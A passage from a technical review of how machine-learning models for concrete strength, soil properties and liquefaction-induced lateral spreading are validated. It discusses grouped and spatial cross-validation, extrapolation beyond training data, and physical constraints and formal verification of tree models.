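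Spatial validation applies the same idea to distance. How much ground to hold out depends on how far the next prediction will be from existing data. *GeoWarp* (2025), which uses cone penetration tests to estimate seabed properties between soundings, was tested by predicting each whole sounding from the others at the same site. Leaving out individual readings would be much too easy a test, because the readings just above and below would remain in training. A designer using this method always has some soundings from the site, so leaving out the whole site would test a different situation. Leaving out single boreholes is also reasonable at the Japanese airport described earlier, where neighbouring boreholes are about 40 metres apart. For a road that will run several kilometres past the last borehole, the analyst should hold out blocks wider than the 50 to 100 metres over which soil properties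 are correlated. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* cites evidence from mapping studies that random splits can overstate AUC by as much as 0.16 compared with spatial blocks.

Nested validation keeps the data used to tune a model separate from the data used to test it. In the outer loop, the analyst sets aside one fold for the final test. In the inner loop, the analyst divides the remaining data into folds, uses them to compare settings, and picks the best. The analyst then refits the model with those settings on all the inner data, scores it on the outer fold, and repeats the whole procedure for each outer fold. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 40 candidate settings, the number Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal tried, this takes 5 × (5 × 40 + 1) = 1,005 fits, which need little computing time for a dataset of a few hundred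 rows.

Nested cross-validation can still put rows from the same study in both the training and test data unless the folds are also grouped by study. *Data driven modeling and experimental validation of alkali activated materials* (2026) reports an average R² of 0.837 from nested cross-validation on more than 1,000 fly-ash concretes. That is a fair estimate of accuracy for a new laboratory only if all rows from each study were kept in the same fold.

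The inner folds matter too, because they determine how complex the tuned model will be. Yu, Varkey and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Prediction of Undrained Shear Strength*, tuned boosted trees on clay data with both ordinary folds and folds that kept each site's data together. The best model had 47 trees with up to six levels of splits under ordinary folds, but only 14 trees with up to two levels under folds grouped by site.

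### A new study compared with a new row

In a paper of August 2026, Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal tested how much grouping matters. They trained four models on their 963 mixes and scored them on a random 20%. Then they held out one publication at a time, trained the models on all the others and calculated R² within the held-out publication. One of the 86 publications had a single usable mix, for which R² is undefined, so each model had 85 results.

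| Model | R², random split | Median R², held-out studies | Studies with negative R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, tuned | 0.801 | −0.328 | 49 of 85 |
| Random forest | 0.760 | −0.304 | 53 of 85 |
| Boosted trees, standard settings | 0.740 | −0.523 | 54 of 85 |
| Linear regression | 0.353 | −0.691 | 71 of 85 |

The tuned boosted trees reached an R² of 0.5 or more in only 14 of the held-out studies. In more than half of the held-out studies, predicting the study's average strength for every mix would have been more accurate, although nobody would know that average in advance.

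Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal consider hidden habits of each laboratory the likely explanation. They note that studies also differ in their ranges of ingredients, their testing standards and the reactivity of their slag and ash, and that the comparison can't separate these causes. As a check, their published code includes a classifier that predicts which study a row came from using only its inputs. If the classifier succeeds, the strength model can identify studies too.

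The R² and RMSE pooled over all the held-out studies were released with the code but, unfortunately, not printed in the paper. Without them, a median of −0.328 is easy to misread.

### Why R² can be negative for one study and positive overall

The same errors give a lower R² on data with less spread, and a single study usually has a narrow spread.

Suppose the variance of strength across a whole dataset is 1.0, made up of three independent parts:

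- 0.3 from the recorded inputs, such as slag content and curing
- 0.5 from study offsets, the amount by which each study's results are all high or all low
- 0.2 from noise that no model can predict

Suppose also that the model learns the effect of the inputs perfectly. With a random split it can learn each study's offset too, because other rows from that study are in training. Only the noise remains as error, so

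R² = 1 − 0.2/1.0 = 0.8

For a study held out of training, the model has no way to know the offset, and the error variance is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Pooled over many held-out studies,

R² = 1 − 0.7/1.0 = 0.3

Now look at one study alone. Its offset is the same for every row and so adds nothing to the spread. Its inputs also vary less than those of the whole dataset, because a research team usually changes only one or two ingredients at a time. If the inputs contribute 0.15 and the noise 0.2, the variance within the study is 0.35. The average squared error is still 0.7, so

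R² = 1 − 0.7/0.35 = −1

The same predictions have an R² of 0.3 across all the new studies, but about −1 within a single study with a typical squared error.

If the offsets in the example follow a normal distribution, many studies have small offsets and some have large ones. The median squared offset is about 0.23, so the median study has an R² of 1 − (0.23 + 0.2)/0.35, or about −0.2, and about 58% of the studies have a negative R². In the real data, the tuned boosted trees had a median R² of −0.33, and 49 of 85 studies, also 58%, were negative. The close match is partly luck, since the invented numbers could not produce any study with an R² above 0.5 and the real data had 14. Still, it means the published median is compatible with a modest positive pooled R².

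Even so, the drop in R² from 0.8 to 0.3 is a real loss of accuracy. The RMSE nearly doubles, from about 0.45 to 0.84 standard deviations of the data. For data with a standard deviation of 16 MPa, like the alkali-activated mixes, it would rise from about 7 MPa to about 13 MPa. Those two errors are more useful to an engineer than any of the R² values, so a paper that holds out whole studies should report the pooled RMSE and R² alongside the results for each study. It should also report the score from predicting the average of the training data, which Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal list as work still to be done.

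### Other evidence from held-out sources

Samiadel and Soleimani (2026), in *Heterogeneity-Aware Stacked Machine Learning for Predicting High-Performance Concrete Compressive Strength*, combined 1,525 mixes from five source datasets. They trained sixteen algorithms and then fitted another model to combine their predictions, a method called stacking. In ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, every version had an R² of 0.97 or 0.98. Accuracy fell when they held out one whole source at a time, and they concluded that models trained on mixed sources can appear to generalise better than they do. Stacking was about as accurate as the best single model, though steadier across sources. Five sources give only five held-out results, so any average of them is very uncertain.

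Earlier studies had found the same pattern. *Comparison of machine learning techniques to predict the compressive strength of concrete* (Paixão, Penido and colleagues, 2022) tested models built on the standard 1998 dataset, much of which comes from Taiwanese research of the late 1980s and 1990s. The researchers kept the 329 rows with 28-day strengths between 15 and 50 MPa, and four algorithms had an R² of 0.79 to 0.83 in ten-fold cross-validation. They then collected 22 mixes from 11 publications in eight countries, and the R² was 0.37 to 0.59 on these mixes.

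Part of that fall in R² comes from the narrower spread of the new mixes. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 8 MPa for the 329 training mixes and about 6 MPa for the 22 new ones, so the same error would lower R² more on the new mixes. The RMSE rose only from 3.4–3.7 MPa to 3.8–4.7 MPa, while the average absolute error rose more, from about 2 MPa to between 3 and 4 MPa. The models did get worse, but less than the R² suggests, and 22 mixes are too few to measure the difference precisely.

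Yu and colleagues found a larger effect in soil. They used cone penetration tests to predict the undrained shear strength of clay, which is its strength when it is loaded too quickly for water to drain out. They had 526 measurements from 40 sites in 12 regions, from Norway to Venezuela. With ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, five algorithms had an R² of 0.73 to 0.76. When the folds were grouped by site, R² ranged from −0.95 for a random forest to 0.13 for a neural network. The RMSE rose from 15–16 kilopascals (kPa) to 20–23 kPa, an increase of between a quarter and a half. Because these R² values are averages over the folds, they exaggerate the loss of accuracy in the same way as the single-study values in the worked example.

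They also tested the models on 20 samples from a polder near Leiden, in the Netherlands, that were not used in training. Boosted trees had the best R², at 0.23, with an RMSE of only 4.6 kPa. The polder's clay varies little in strength, with a standard deviation of about 5 kPa, so even small errors give a low R². Tuning with grouped folds changed the settings of four algorithms, and three of them did worse on the polder than with settings from ordinary folds. Twenty samples are too few to settle whether grouped tuning produces better models, but a more realistic estimate of accuracy doesn't guarantee a better model.

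A model can also fail on new groups when the data don't come from laboratories. The 3,512 steel channels that Esteghamati and colleagues used were computer simulations, so hidden laboratory habits and measurement errors could not affect the data. The simulations covered only nine combinations of steel thickness and slot length, the two inputs that matter most. With random folds, the training data always contained many channels almost identical to those in the test fold. The team compared random folds with folds that held out whole combinations.

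On random folds, a random forest tuned for them had an RMSE of 5,591, in the dataset's units of force, against 20,830 for a linear model using all the inputs. On held-out combinations, the forest's RMSE rose to 37,320 and the linear model's to 26,674. The untuned forest, much less accurate than the tuned one on random folds, did better than it here, at 27,240. A simpler linear model, fitted to the logarithm of the strength with thickness, slot length and their product, did best, at 24,106. Some of the held-out combinations were in the middle of the range, where an engineer might expect a model to be safe. For a thickness missing from the data, a forest can only return the average of channels with other thicknesses, while a linear model follows the slope between them. Anyone choosing a model by its score on random folds would have picked the one that did worst on new combinations.

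### Testing models that predict rare failures

Models that classify a case as safe or unsafe are usually scored by accuracy, the share of cases they classify correctly. Accuracy is a poor measure when failures are rare. Kumar gives the example of a liquefaction database with 5,000 cases, of which 200, or 4%, liquefied. A model that always predicts "safe" is right in 96% of the cases but misses every failure.

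Two other measures are more useful. Recall is the share of actual failures that the model detects, and precision is the share of its warnings that turn out to be right. They combine in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a better model warns about 300 of the 5,000 sites and 150 of those did liquefy. Its recall is 150/200, or 0.75, its precision is 150/300, or 0.5, and its F1 is 0.6. It misses 50 failures and raises 150 false alarms, so its accuracy is 96%. The model that always predicts "safe" has the same accuracy but a recall of zero. Kumar recommends reporting recall and F1 for such problems, and adds that a missed failure usually has far worse consequences than a false alarm.

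Precision also depends on how common failures are. If the same model were used in a region where 1% of sites liquefy instead of 4%, with the same recall and the same false-alarm rate among safe sites, its precision would fall from 0.5 to about 0.2. About four in five warnings would then be wrong.

Small test sets make recall very uncertain. A random 20% of Kumar's database would contain about 40 liquefied sites, but a whole dataset of 200 cases with the same share of failures would contain only eight, and each one would change recall by 12.5 percentage points. Grouping cases by site makes recall harder to estimate because some sites may have no failures. Analysts can partly balance the folds by assigning whole groups so that each fold has a similar share of failures, but this is not always possible with few groups.

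Class imbalance can also hide a model's failure to transfer to new sites. *An Integrated Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Framework for Mapping Hazard* (2026) classifies land at four sites by the hazard from leached metals, using satellite, soil and climate data. A random forest had an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.92 when trained and tested within one site, and 0.73 to 0.75 when trained on three sites and tested on the fourth. Always predicting the more common class would have done just as well on the fourth site, because that class made up 74% to 76% of the test samples. The F1 score averaged over the two classes fell to between 0.42 and 0.45, close to the score of about 0.43 from always predicting a class with a 74% share, so the forest had learned almost nothing useful for a new site. The researchers attribute this partly to inputs such as humidity and soil texture, which change gradually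 within a site but cover different ranges of values from one site to another.

### When a random split is the right test

Grouped validation can also be the wrong test. If a ready-mix plant trains a model on its own records and uses it only for its own concrete, future batches will come from a source already in the training data. It is then fair for the model to learn patterns specific to the plant's cement, aggregate and testing habits. In the worked example, the model's error at the plant would match that of the random split, with an R² of 0.8. Holding out whole plants would give an R² of 0.3, which might lead the owner to drop a useful model.

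Several of the researchers who found large drops in accuracy recommend using models at the laboratories or sites that supplied their training data. Paixão and colleagues advise limiting models for concrete mix design to the laboratories that trained them until broader databases exist. Yu and colleagues suggest either training and using a model on specific sites where some data are already available, or collecting much larger datasets. In mapping, *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) cites a finding that strict tests using spatial blocks grossly underestimate a map's accuracy within the region sampled. The farm-machinery researchers still held out whole sites, because a working machine has to cross fields that were not in its training data.

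The disagreement is mostly about who will use the model. A random split is hard to justify for most models built from published papers, because an engineer who downloads one is unlikely to work in any of the laboratories that produced its data. Even grouped validation may be optimistic, because every held-out study is still a laboratory study and concrete on a building site differs in additional ways.

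A random split can also mislead when all the data come from a single source, because it mixes past and future. A model may be tested on March's concrete after training on April's. If the plant changed its cement supplier in April, a random split would put some of the new concrete in training and hide any loss of accuracy caused by the change. Training on the earlier months and testing on the latest ones avoids this. In Roth's experiment, random folds raised AUC by 0.023 on average on 14 datasets with genuine dates, and by almost nothing on datasets where conditions did not drift over time.

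Many real uses fall between a known source and an entirely new one. For example, a contractor may have three test results from a new plant before relying on a model there. The fair test is to hold out each plant in turn, give the model three of its results and score it on the rest. In the worked example, the average error on three results would estimate the plant's offset with an error variance of 0.2/3, or about 0.07. The total error variance would be 0.27 instead of 0.7, and the pooled R² would be 0.73, close to the 0.8 for a source already in the data.

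## What happens when conditions differ from the training data?

Held-out plants and sites resemble those in the training data in most respects. Engineers also need predictions for conditions that differ more, such as a heavier load, a deeper beam or a new kind of aggregate. A domain shift is any difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those in which the model is used. The simplest kind to study is an input outside the range of the training data, where the prediction depends almost entirely on the type of model.

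### Past the end of the data

Tree models' predictions stop changing once an input goes beyond the range of the training data. In *Machine Learning Methods for Predicting the Field Compressive Strength of Concrete*, DeRousseau, Laftchiev and colleagues (2019) fitted a tree to 1,681 mixes from the Colorado Department of Transportation. Its first rule separated mixes with less than 338 kg/m³ of cement from the rest, and the mix with the most cement had 534 kg/m³. A mix with 600 kg/m³, otherwise identical to that one, would follow the same rules and get the same predicted strength. A random forest averages hundreds of such trees, so its predictions also stay constant beyond the data, and they can never exceed the highest strength in the training data. Boosted trees can predict slightly higher strengths because they add up corrections, but these predictions too are constant beyond the data.

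How a neural network behaves outside its training data depends on the fixed nonlinear function inside each unit. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A network of these units produces linear pieces joined together, and past the last join it continues in a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves this for two-layer networks. Two older functions, tanh and sigmoid, level off at fixed values, so networks that use them tend to level off too. A network does not always behave like its individual units, though. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, rises on one side and levels off on the other, but the GELU network in *Exactness at Inference* (2026) diverged on both sides.

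Kumar shows how much this matters with a settlement problem. A building on clay sinks quickly at first and then more and more slowly as water drains out of the soil:

S(t) = S∞(1 − e^(−αt))

Here S∞ is the final settlement, 100 mm, and α is 0.5 per year. Kumar trained three networks on 20 readings from the first two years and used them to predict the settlement at year ten, which is 99.3 mm by the formula. The networks differed only in their activation function, and all three fitted the readings to within about 2 to 3 mm. For year ten, the ReLU network predicted about 290 mm, and the tanh and sigmoid networks predicted 60 to 61 mm.

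The formula gives 63 mm at year two, so the tanh and sigmoid networks predicted slightly less settlement after ten years than had already happened after two. The ReLU network's prediction rose by about 28 mm a year, close to the average rate over the first two years, although the true rate had dropped to 18 mm a year by the end of year two. A random forest, which Kumar did not include, would have stayed near the last readings, at just over 60 mm. An engineer could not choose between these models by how well they fit the readings.

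Concrete gains strength with age along a similar curve. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) used the standard concrete dataset to train networks on samples up to 15 days old and test them on the 706 older ones. An ordinary network did far worse on these than within the range of its data. The researchers then added a penalty that pushed the network's average response to age towards a logarithmic curve. The penalty helped little when they applied it only at the ages in the training data, but applying it across the whole range of ages reduced the error almost to its level within the data. The network could extrapolate because the researchers already knew the shape of the curve and imposed it where they needed predictions. Networks trained on governing equations are also limited by the need for this prior knowledge.

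### Inside every range but outside the data

A case can also lie outside the data when every input is within its range. Clays with more water usually have a lower unit weight. Suppose the water contents in a dataset average 70% with a standard deviation of 20%, and the unit weights average 16 kN/m³ with a standard deviation of 1 kN/m³. A sample with a water content of 100% and a unit weight of 17.5 kN/m³ is well inside both ranges, but no soil in the dataset is both that wet and that heavy.

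The convex hull makes this idea exact. It is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points. With two inputs, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A case is inside the hull if its inputs are a weighted average of the training inputs, with no negative weights. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the standard definition, in which a prediction inside the hull is interpolation and one outside is extrapolation.

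With many inputs, most new cases fall outside the convex hull of the training data. If a dataset the size of the wall data, with 164 walls and eleven inputs, had independent and normally distributed inputs, a typical wall would be about √11, or 3.3, standard deviations from the average wall, because small deviations add up across the inputs. Along any one direction, however, the most extreme of the 164 walls would usually be only about 2.7 standard deviations out. A typical new wall would therefore lie beyond all the others in its own direction, and so outside the hull. About 87% of new walls would pass a range check on all eleven inputs, but fewer than a quarter would be inside the hull.

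More training data help surprisingly little when a model has many inputs. Balestriero and colleagues described images by 10, 20 or 30 numbers each and checked whether test images fell inside the hull of at least 50,000 training images. With 10 numbers, between 81% and 95% of test images did, depending on the images and the method of describing them. With 30 numbers, between 0% and 22% did. Kumar applies the argument to liquefaction models, which can easily have eight inputs.

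Predictions outside the hull can still be accurate. Image classifiers work well even though almost all the images they classify lie outside it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) offers a partial explanation: real test images lie much closer to the hull than random data would. Models can also fail inside the hull, as the forests trained on steel channels also did in the middle of the range.

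### From the laboratory to the site

Sometimes the whole population differs from the training data, including in ways that the dataset does not record. DeRousseau and colleagues tested this with the 1,681 Colorado mixes, which came from real projects, and 311 laboratory mixes from the standard dataset. A random forest trained on the laboratory mixes had an R² of 0.80 on other laboratory mixes. On the site mixes its RMSE was 11.4 MPa, compared with 5.0 MPa for a forest trained on site mixes. The site strengths had a standard deviation of only about 7 MPa, so predicting the site average every time would have been more accurate than the laboratory model.

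The laboratory model also tended to overestimate strength, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. DeRousseau and colleagues think the likely cause is that laboratories cure concrete in ideal conditions. Air may also have contributed, since the site mixes contained 6.6% air on average, which lowers strength, and the laboratory dataset has no column for it. When site mixes made up just 10% of the training data, the RMSE fell by 43%, to about 6.5 MPa.

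More recent studies train their models on industrial concrete from the start. Etim, Arab and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Based Analysis of Industrially Produced Concrete*, used 2,617 samples from a year's production at a British ready-mix supplier. Their best model, a form of boosted trees, had an R² of 0.75. Islam, Al Muzaddid and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Assessment of Concrete Compressive Strength Prediction at Industry Scale*, used about 70,000 cylinder tests from one American infrastructure project. Their best network had an R² of 0.90 at 28 days, with an average error of about 1 MPa.

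These results show that a model can predict the strength of industrial concrete from records of the same project, but they are little evidence of how well it would work on another project. Islam and colleagues split their tests at random, and one input was a code identifying which of 142 mixes the concrete came from. With about 490 tests for each code, the network could learn the usual strength of each mix, but a mix from another project would have a code that never appeared in training. Their inputs also include the fracture pattern, which is unknown until the cylinder has broken. They recommend testing the approach in other regions and on other types of project.

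Some apparent differences between sites may come from differences between testing laboratories. MIT CSHub (2025), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Concrete Sustainability Hub, looked at one concrete mix from one plant, with nearly constant cement content. Average 28-day strengths measured by four outside laboratories ranged from about 33 to 37 MPa.

### New materials

Recycled-aggregate concrete replaces some of the stone or sand with crushed old concrete, and the old mortar stuck to the pieces usually weakens the new concrete. *Comparative Performance Analysis of Machine Learning Models for Compressive Strength Prediction* (2025) trained models on the 1,030 conventional mixes of the standard dataset to predict the strength of recycled-aggregate concrete. The best single model had an R² of 0.92 on held-out conventional mixes. The researchers also checked it against 952 samples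 from five other publications and judged the result good, but their discussion of that check gives a plot and no R² or RMSE.

None of the model's eight inputs describes the recycled aggregate. Two mixes with the same weights of everything, one with natural stone and one with crushed concrete, would get the same prediction. To account for the difference, the researchers converted the conventional data with a strength formula whose coefficients depend on the aggregate. One coefficient, which multiplies the whole result, ranges from 0.33 to 0.56 for concrete with fully recycled coarse aggregate and natural sand. That range alone could change the calculated strength by 70%, so the correction may be less certain than the model. The study is weak evidence that a model can be transferred from conventional to recycled concrete.

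*Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer test of a change in material. The researchers used language models to collect 8,979 concrete records from 278 publications. They trained boosted trees on concretes with plain cement or cement plus one substitute, such as fly ash or slag, then predicted the strength of concretes with two or three substitutes. The RMSE was above 14 MPa even with all the training data.

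Adding about 50 tests of the more complex mixes reduced the error to 10 MPa when the inputs also described the chemistry and fineness of the binder. Without those inputs, the same improvement took more than 100 tests. If some of the added tests came from the same publications as the test mixes, part of the gain would come from the model learning patterns specific to those laboratories. Even so, 50 tests is feasible for a company adopting a new binder.

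### Larger members

Most test specimens are small, so predictions for large members often go beyond the data. Strength falls as members get larger (the size effect), and the loss can be considerable. *Quasi-Brittle Fracture* (2025) cites tests on beams of three sizes made from the same concrete. Nominal strength (the breaking load converted to a stress) averaged 6.15 MPa for the small beams, 4.7 MPa for the medium ones and 4.25 MPa for the large ones. *Size Effect of Slender and Thick Reinforced Concrete Members Without Transverse Reinforcement* reports the same trend in shear from computer simulations of beams 1 to 4 metres deep.

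Learned models can include depth as an input, and in 2004 a neural network built to reproduce the size effect did so. David, Olalusi and colleagues found in *Suitability of Mechanics-Based and Optimized Machine Learning-Based Models* that width and depth had the most influence on predicted shear strength. That does not show that a model has learned the size effect, because a larger cross-section carries more force anyway.

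A tree model's error outside its training data can be safe or dangerous, depending on which quantity it predicts. For example, an engineer might use a random forest trained on beams up to 1 metre deep for a beam 2 metres deep. For beams without stirrups (the steel loops that resist shear), the American concrete code, ACI 318-19, multiplies the shear stress by √(2/(1 + 0.004d)), where d is the depth in millimetres. This factor is 0.63 at 1 metre and 0.47 at 2 metres. A forest that predicts shear stress would stay at the 1-metre value and overestimate the deeper beam's strength by about a third. A forest that predicts total shear force would also stay at the 1-metre value, but it would underestimate the strength, because the deeper beam can carry about 1.5 times as much force.

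### How to detect a case outside the data

The simplest check compares each input with its minimum and maximum in the training data. The recycled-concrete researchers built one into their software, which tells users whether their entries are within the valid ranges. This check catches the 2-metre beam but misses the wet, heavy clay and inputs that fall in gaps within the range.

A convex hull check flags the clay as outside the training data. It tests whether a new case is a weighted average of the training cases, which a computer can do quickly. With many inputs and few training rows, however, it flags nearly every new case, including ones the model predicts well. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the check as useless once there are more inputs than training rows.

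Distance measures give a degree of unfamiliarity instead of a yes or no. The Mahalanobis distance counts standard deviations from the average case while allowing for correlations between inputs. For two inputs with correlation r, measured as z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages, it is

D = √( (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²) )

In the clay example, both inputs are 1.5 standard deviations above average. If their correlation is −0.9, D is 6.7, so the sample is far outside the data. For an equally wet sample that is 1.5 standard deviations lighter than average, D is only 1.5. The measure works best when the data form a single oval cloud. D does not detect a gap between two clusters, because a case in the gap is close to the average even if no training case is near it. The distance to the nearest training case would reveal the gap. Both measures count every input, including those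 that hardly affect strength, so they can raise false alarms.

Another check is to train several models and compare their predictions. Esteghamati and colleagues found two random forests for wall drift that were almost equally accurate on the test walls but shared only one of their four inputs. They also found that a support vector model and a forest differed on the effect of extra steel ties at the ends of the wall, which raised the predicted drift capacity in one and lowered it in the other. Models like these can score equally well on the test data and make different predictions for an unusual wall, so disagreement between them is a useful warning.

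Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models can share the same error. In Kumar's experiment, the tanh and sigmoid networks' predictions for year ten agreed to within about a millimetre, but both were about 39 mm too low. Only a comparison with the ReLU network would have revealed the problem, so the set of models should include some that behave differently beyond the range of the training data.

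None of these checks detects a change in a factor that the data leave out. A site mix and a laboratory mix with the same recipe have identical inputs, so the distance between them is zero and every model gives both the same prediction. To find such a shift, the engineer has to test specimens from the new setting and compare the results with the predictions.

### The limits written into code formulas

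Code formulas are also based on limited data, and code committees often write the limits into the formula. Eurocode 2's shear formula for members without stirrups counts longitudinal steel only up to 2% of the cross-section, so a beam with 3% is treated as having 2%. For most beams, ACI 318-19 gives no extra shear strength for concrete above about 69 MPa. The committees chose these caps to be safe. More steel and stronger concrete generally add shear resistance, so ignoring the excess gives a lower estimate. A random forest's predictions also level off outside its training data, but they do so wherever the data end, whether or not that is safe.

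Most code limits apply to one variable at a time, so in principle they have the same weakness as a range check. This weakness matters less for a formula with four or five inputs and a smooth, known shape. Codes also have rules on materials, reinforcement details and workmanship, which the formula leaves out. These rules keep real structures reasonably similar to the tested ones, but a learned model downloaded from a paper doesn't come with them.

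Researchers seldom establish equivalent limits for learned models. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of models that predict equipment deterioration, found that most evidence of generalisation came from conditions the training data already covered, and that studies almost never tested models directly under new conditions.

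## Do physical rules and explanations make a model trustworthy?

Even without test results, an engineer can check whether a model's predictions make physical sense. For example, stronger shaking should never make a given site less likely to slide. A model of the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, broke this rule, and researchers have since tried several remedies on data from the same earthquake.

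The data cover 7,291 sites around the Avon River. Researchers compared images from before and after the earthquake to measure how far the ground had moved. They labelled a site as lateral spreading if it had moved more than about 0.3 metres, and 3,055 sites (42%) met that threshold. The dataset includes each site's groundwater depth, distance to the river, slope, elevation and peak ground acceleration, which expresses the strength of shaking as a fraction of gravity (g).

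Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024), in *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, trained boosted trees on 6,505 sites from this earthquake and classified 84% of the test sites correctly. When they examined how each input affected the predictions, they found that very strong shaking often lowered the predicted risk. This happened because 83% of the training sites with more than 0.52 g had not spread, and many of the strongly shaken sites were on higher ground, further from the river. The data also cover only one earthquake, with shaking between 0.33 and 0.57 g. Shaking changes gradually across a city, so its value at a site partly identifies the neighbourhood, and the trees had probably used it as a substitute for location.

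### Building a rule into the model

A monotone constraint forces a prediction to move in only one direction as an input rises. Boosted-tree software applies it while choosing each split. Suppose the score must not fall as shaking increases. If a split separates sites above 0.42 g from those below, the algorithm accepts it only if the strongly shaken group gets a score at least as high as the other. Later splits cannot raise scores in the weakly shaken group above the midpoint of those two scores, or lower scores in the strongly shaken group below it. Each tree's score therefore never falls as shaking increases, and neither does the sum over all the trees.

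Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when it must follow physical rules, using all 7,291 sites and every input except elevation. Ordinary boosted trees were right at 82.5% of the test sites. Accuracy dropped to 69.3% when Kumar required that the predicted risk never fall with stronger shaking and never rise with deeper groundwater or greater distance from the river. Always predicting "no spreading" would be right at 58% of the sites, so the constraints removed more than half of the model's advantage over that baseline.

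Another approach is to correct the model after training. An explainable boosting machine is a form of boosted trees that learns a separate curve for each input and a small two-way map for each pair of inputs. The score s is the sum of the values read from these curves and maps, plus a constant, and the predicted probability is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

An engineer can look at each curve in an explainable boosting machine and change it. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) found that their groundwater curve lowered the predicted risk where groundwater was less than 0.7 metres below the surface. This is backwards, because shallow groundwater leaves more of the soil saturated. Only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and two of them had spread. The researchers fitted smooth one-directional curves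 to the plausible parts of the groundwater and shaking curves, replaced the river-distance curve with a step, and overwrote the cells of the related two-way maps that differed most from the new curves.

The edited model's accuracy fell from 80% to 75%, mostly because false alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of the test sites. One false alarm was at a site 90 metres from the river that shook at 0.52 g but did not spread. The original model had classified it correctly, largely because its map for river distance and shaking contributed −3.7 to the score, even though strong shaking near a river normally makes spreading more likely. The edited map contributed +3.2, and the model wrongly predicted spreading. The researchers suspect that something missing from the data, such as soil type, had protected the site.

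### Proving that a rule holds everywhere

Neither method guarantees that a model obeys every rule an engineer cares about. Testing sample inputs can reveal a violation but never rule one out, whereas formal verification can do both. A decision tree consists of if-then rules, so a computer can rewrite a whole set of trees as one exact logical formula. A program called a solver then either finds an input within stated ranges that breaks a given physical rule or proves that none exists.

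Kumar illustrates the search with two small trees. Where groundwater is deeper than 2.5 metres, the first tree adds −0.1 to the score if shaking is below 0.42 g and 0.05 if it is above. The second adds 0.2 within a kilometre of the river and −0.3 beyond that. The rule is that the model should never predict spreading, which it does when the total is positive, where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. The solver ignores the first tree's branches for shallow water and searches for a positive total among the remaining combinations. It finds 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, so a strongly shaken site near the river is a counterexample. If the second tree had added −0.06 near the river, the highest possible total would have been −0.01, and the solver would have proved the rule.

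The real model had 100 trees with 2,380 end groups, and a check typically took less than five seconds. Kumar checked four rules:

- **Deep groundwater:** the model should not predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.
- **Stronger shaking:** more shaking should never lower the predicted risk, with the other inputs unchanged.
- **Distant sites:** the model should not predict spreading more than 2.5 kilometres from the river with shaking below 0.35 g.
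- **Distant flat sites:** the model should not predict spreading at distant, weakly shaken sites with a slope below 0.1%.

The last rule covers part of the ground covered by the one before it, so a model that passes the distant-sites rule passes both.

| Model | Test accuracy | Deep groundwater | Stronger shaking | Distant sites | Distant flat sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 82.5% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
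| Boosted trees, three inputs constrained | 69.3% | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken |
| Explainable boosting, unconstrained | 80.1% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Explainable boosting, shaking constrained | 70.5% | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken |
| Explainable boosting, all four inputs constrained | 67.2% | Broken | Proved | Proved | Proved |

Constraints alone were not enough because they control whether an input raises or lowers the prediction, but not how high the prediction is. The constrained boosted trees still predicted a 55% chance of spreading at a site with groundwater just over 5 metres deep, because the site was only 11 metres from the river.

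The solver can find violations that ordinary testing misses. Kumar evaluated the unconstrained trees at 1.6 billion evenly spaced points and found no violation of the distant-sites rule. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds, on almost flat ground between 2,500 and 2,505 metres from the river. An engineer might reasonably ignore it, since the strip is only 5 metres wide and the predicted probability there was 54%, but a pass-or-fail proof treats it the same as a serious error. The fully constrained model broke the groundwater rule by a similarly small margin, with a predicted probability of 50.3%. The unconstrained trees also predicted a 91% chance of spreading at a site with groundwater 5.65 metres deep, which is much harder to dismiss.

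The proofs apply only within the ranges searched, such as shaking between 0.33 and 0.57 g. They also don't show that the model matches how the ground behaves, so a model could satisfy all four rules and still predict badly.

### Why the rules cost accuracy

Kumar also trained 33 versions of these models with different settings and checked their compliance with the shaking rule only, by raising the shaking at 120 sample sites and seeing how the prediction changed. No version combined accuracy above 80% with full compliance. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 84% for the unconstrained versions and from 67% to 71% for the constrained ones.

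Most of the loss comes from the shaking rule, which alone lowered the explainable boosting machine's score by 9.6 percentage points. Constraining the other three inputs lowered it by another 3.3. The threshold rules should be easy to enforce, because a programmer can override the model wherever groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, or wherever a site is distant and weakly shaken. Kumar suggests such overrides as a future extension. Adding them to a model that already obeys the shaking rule would satisfy all four rules, probably with little further loss, since few Christchurch sites meet those conditions.

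The shaking rule lowers the model's accuracy because it applies to a given site with a given soil, and the dataset does not record the soil. If the most strongly shaken district happened to have clayey soil that does not liquefy, then among sites with the same recorded inputs, those with stronger shaking would have spread less often. A model that learned this pattern would be right about Christchurch in 2011, but it would wrongly predict that a stronger earthquake makes spreading less likely at any one of those sites, and designers need to know the effect of a stronger earthquake on a particular site.

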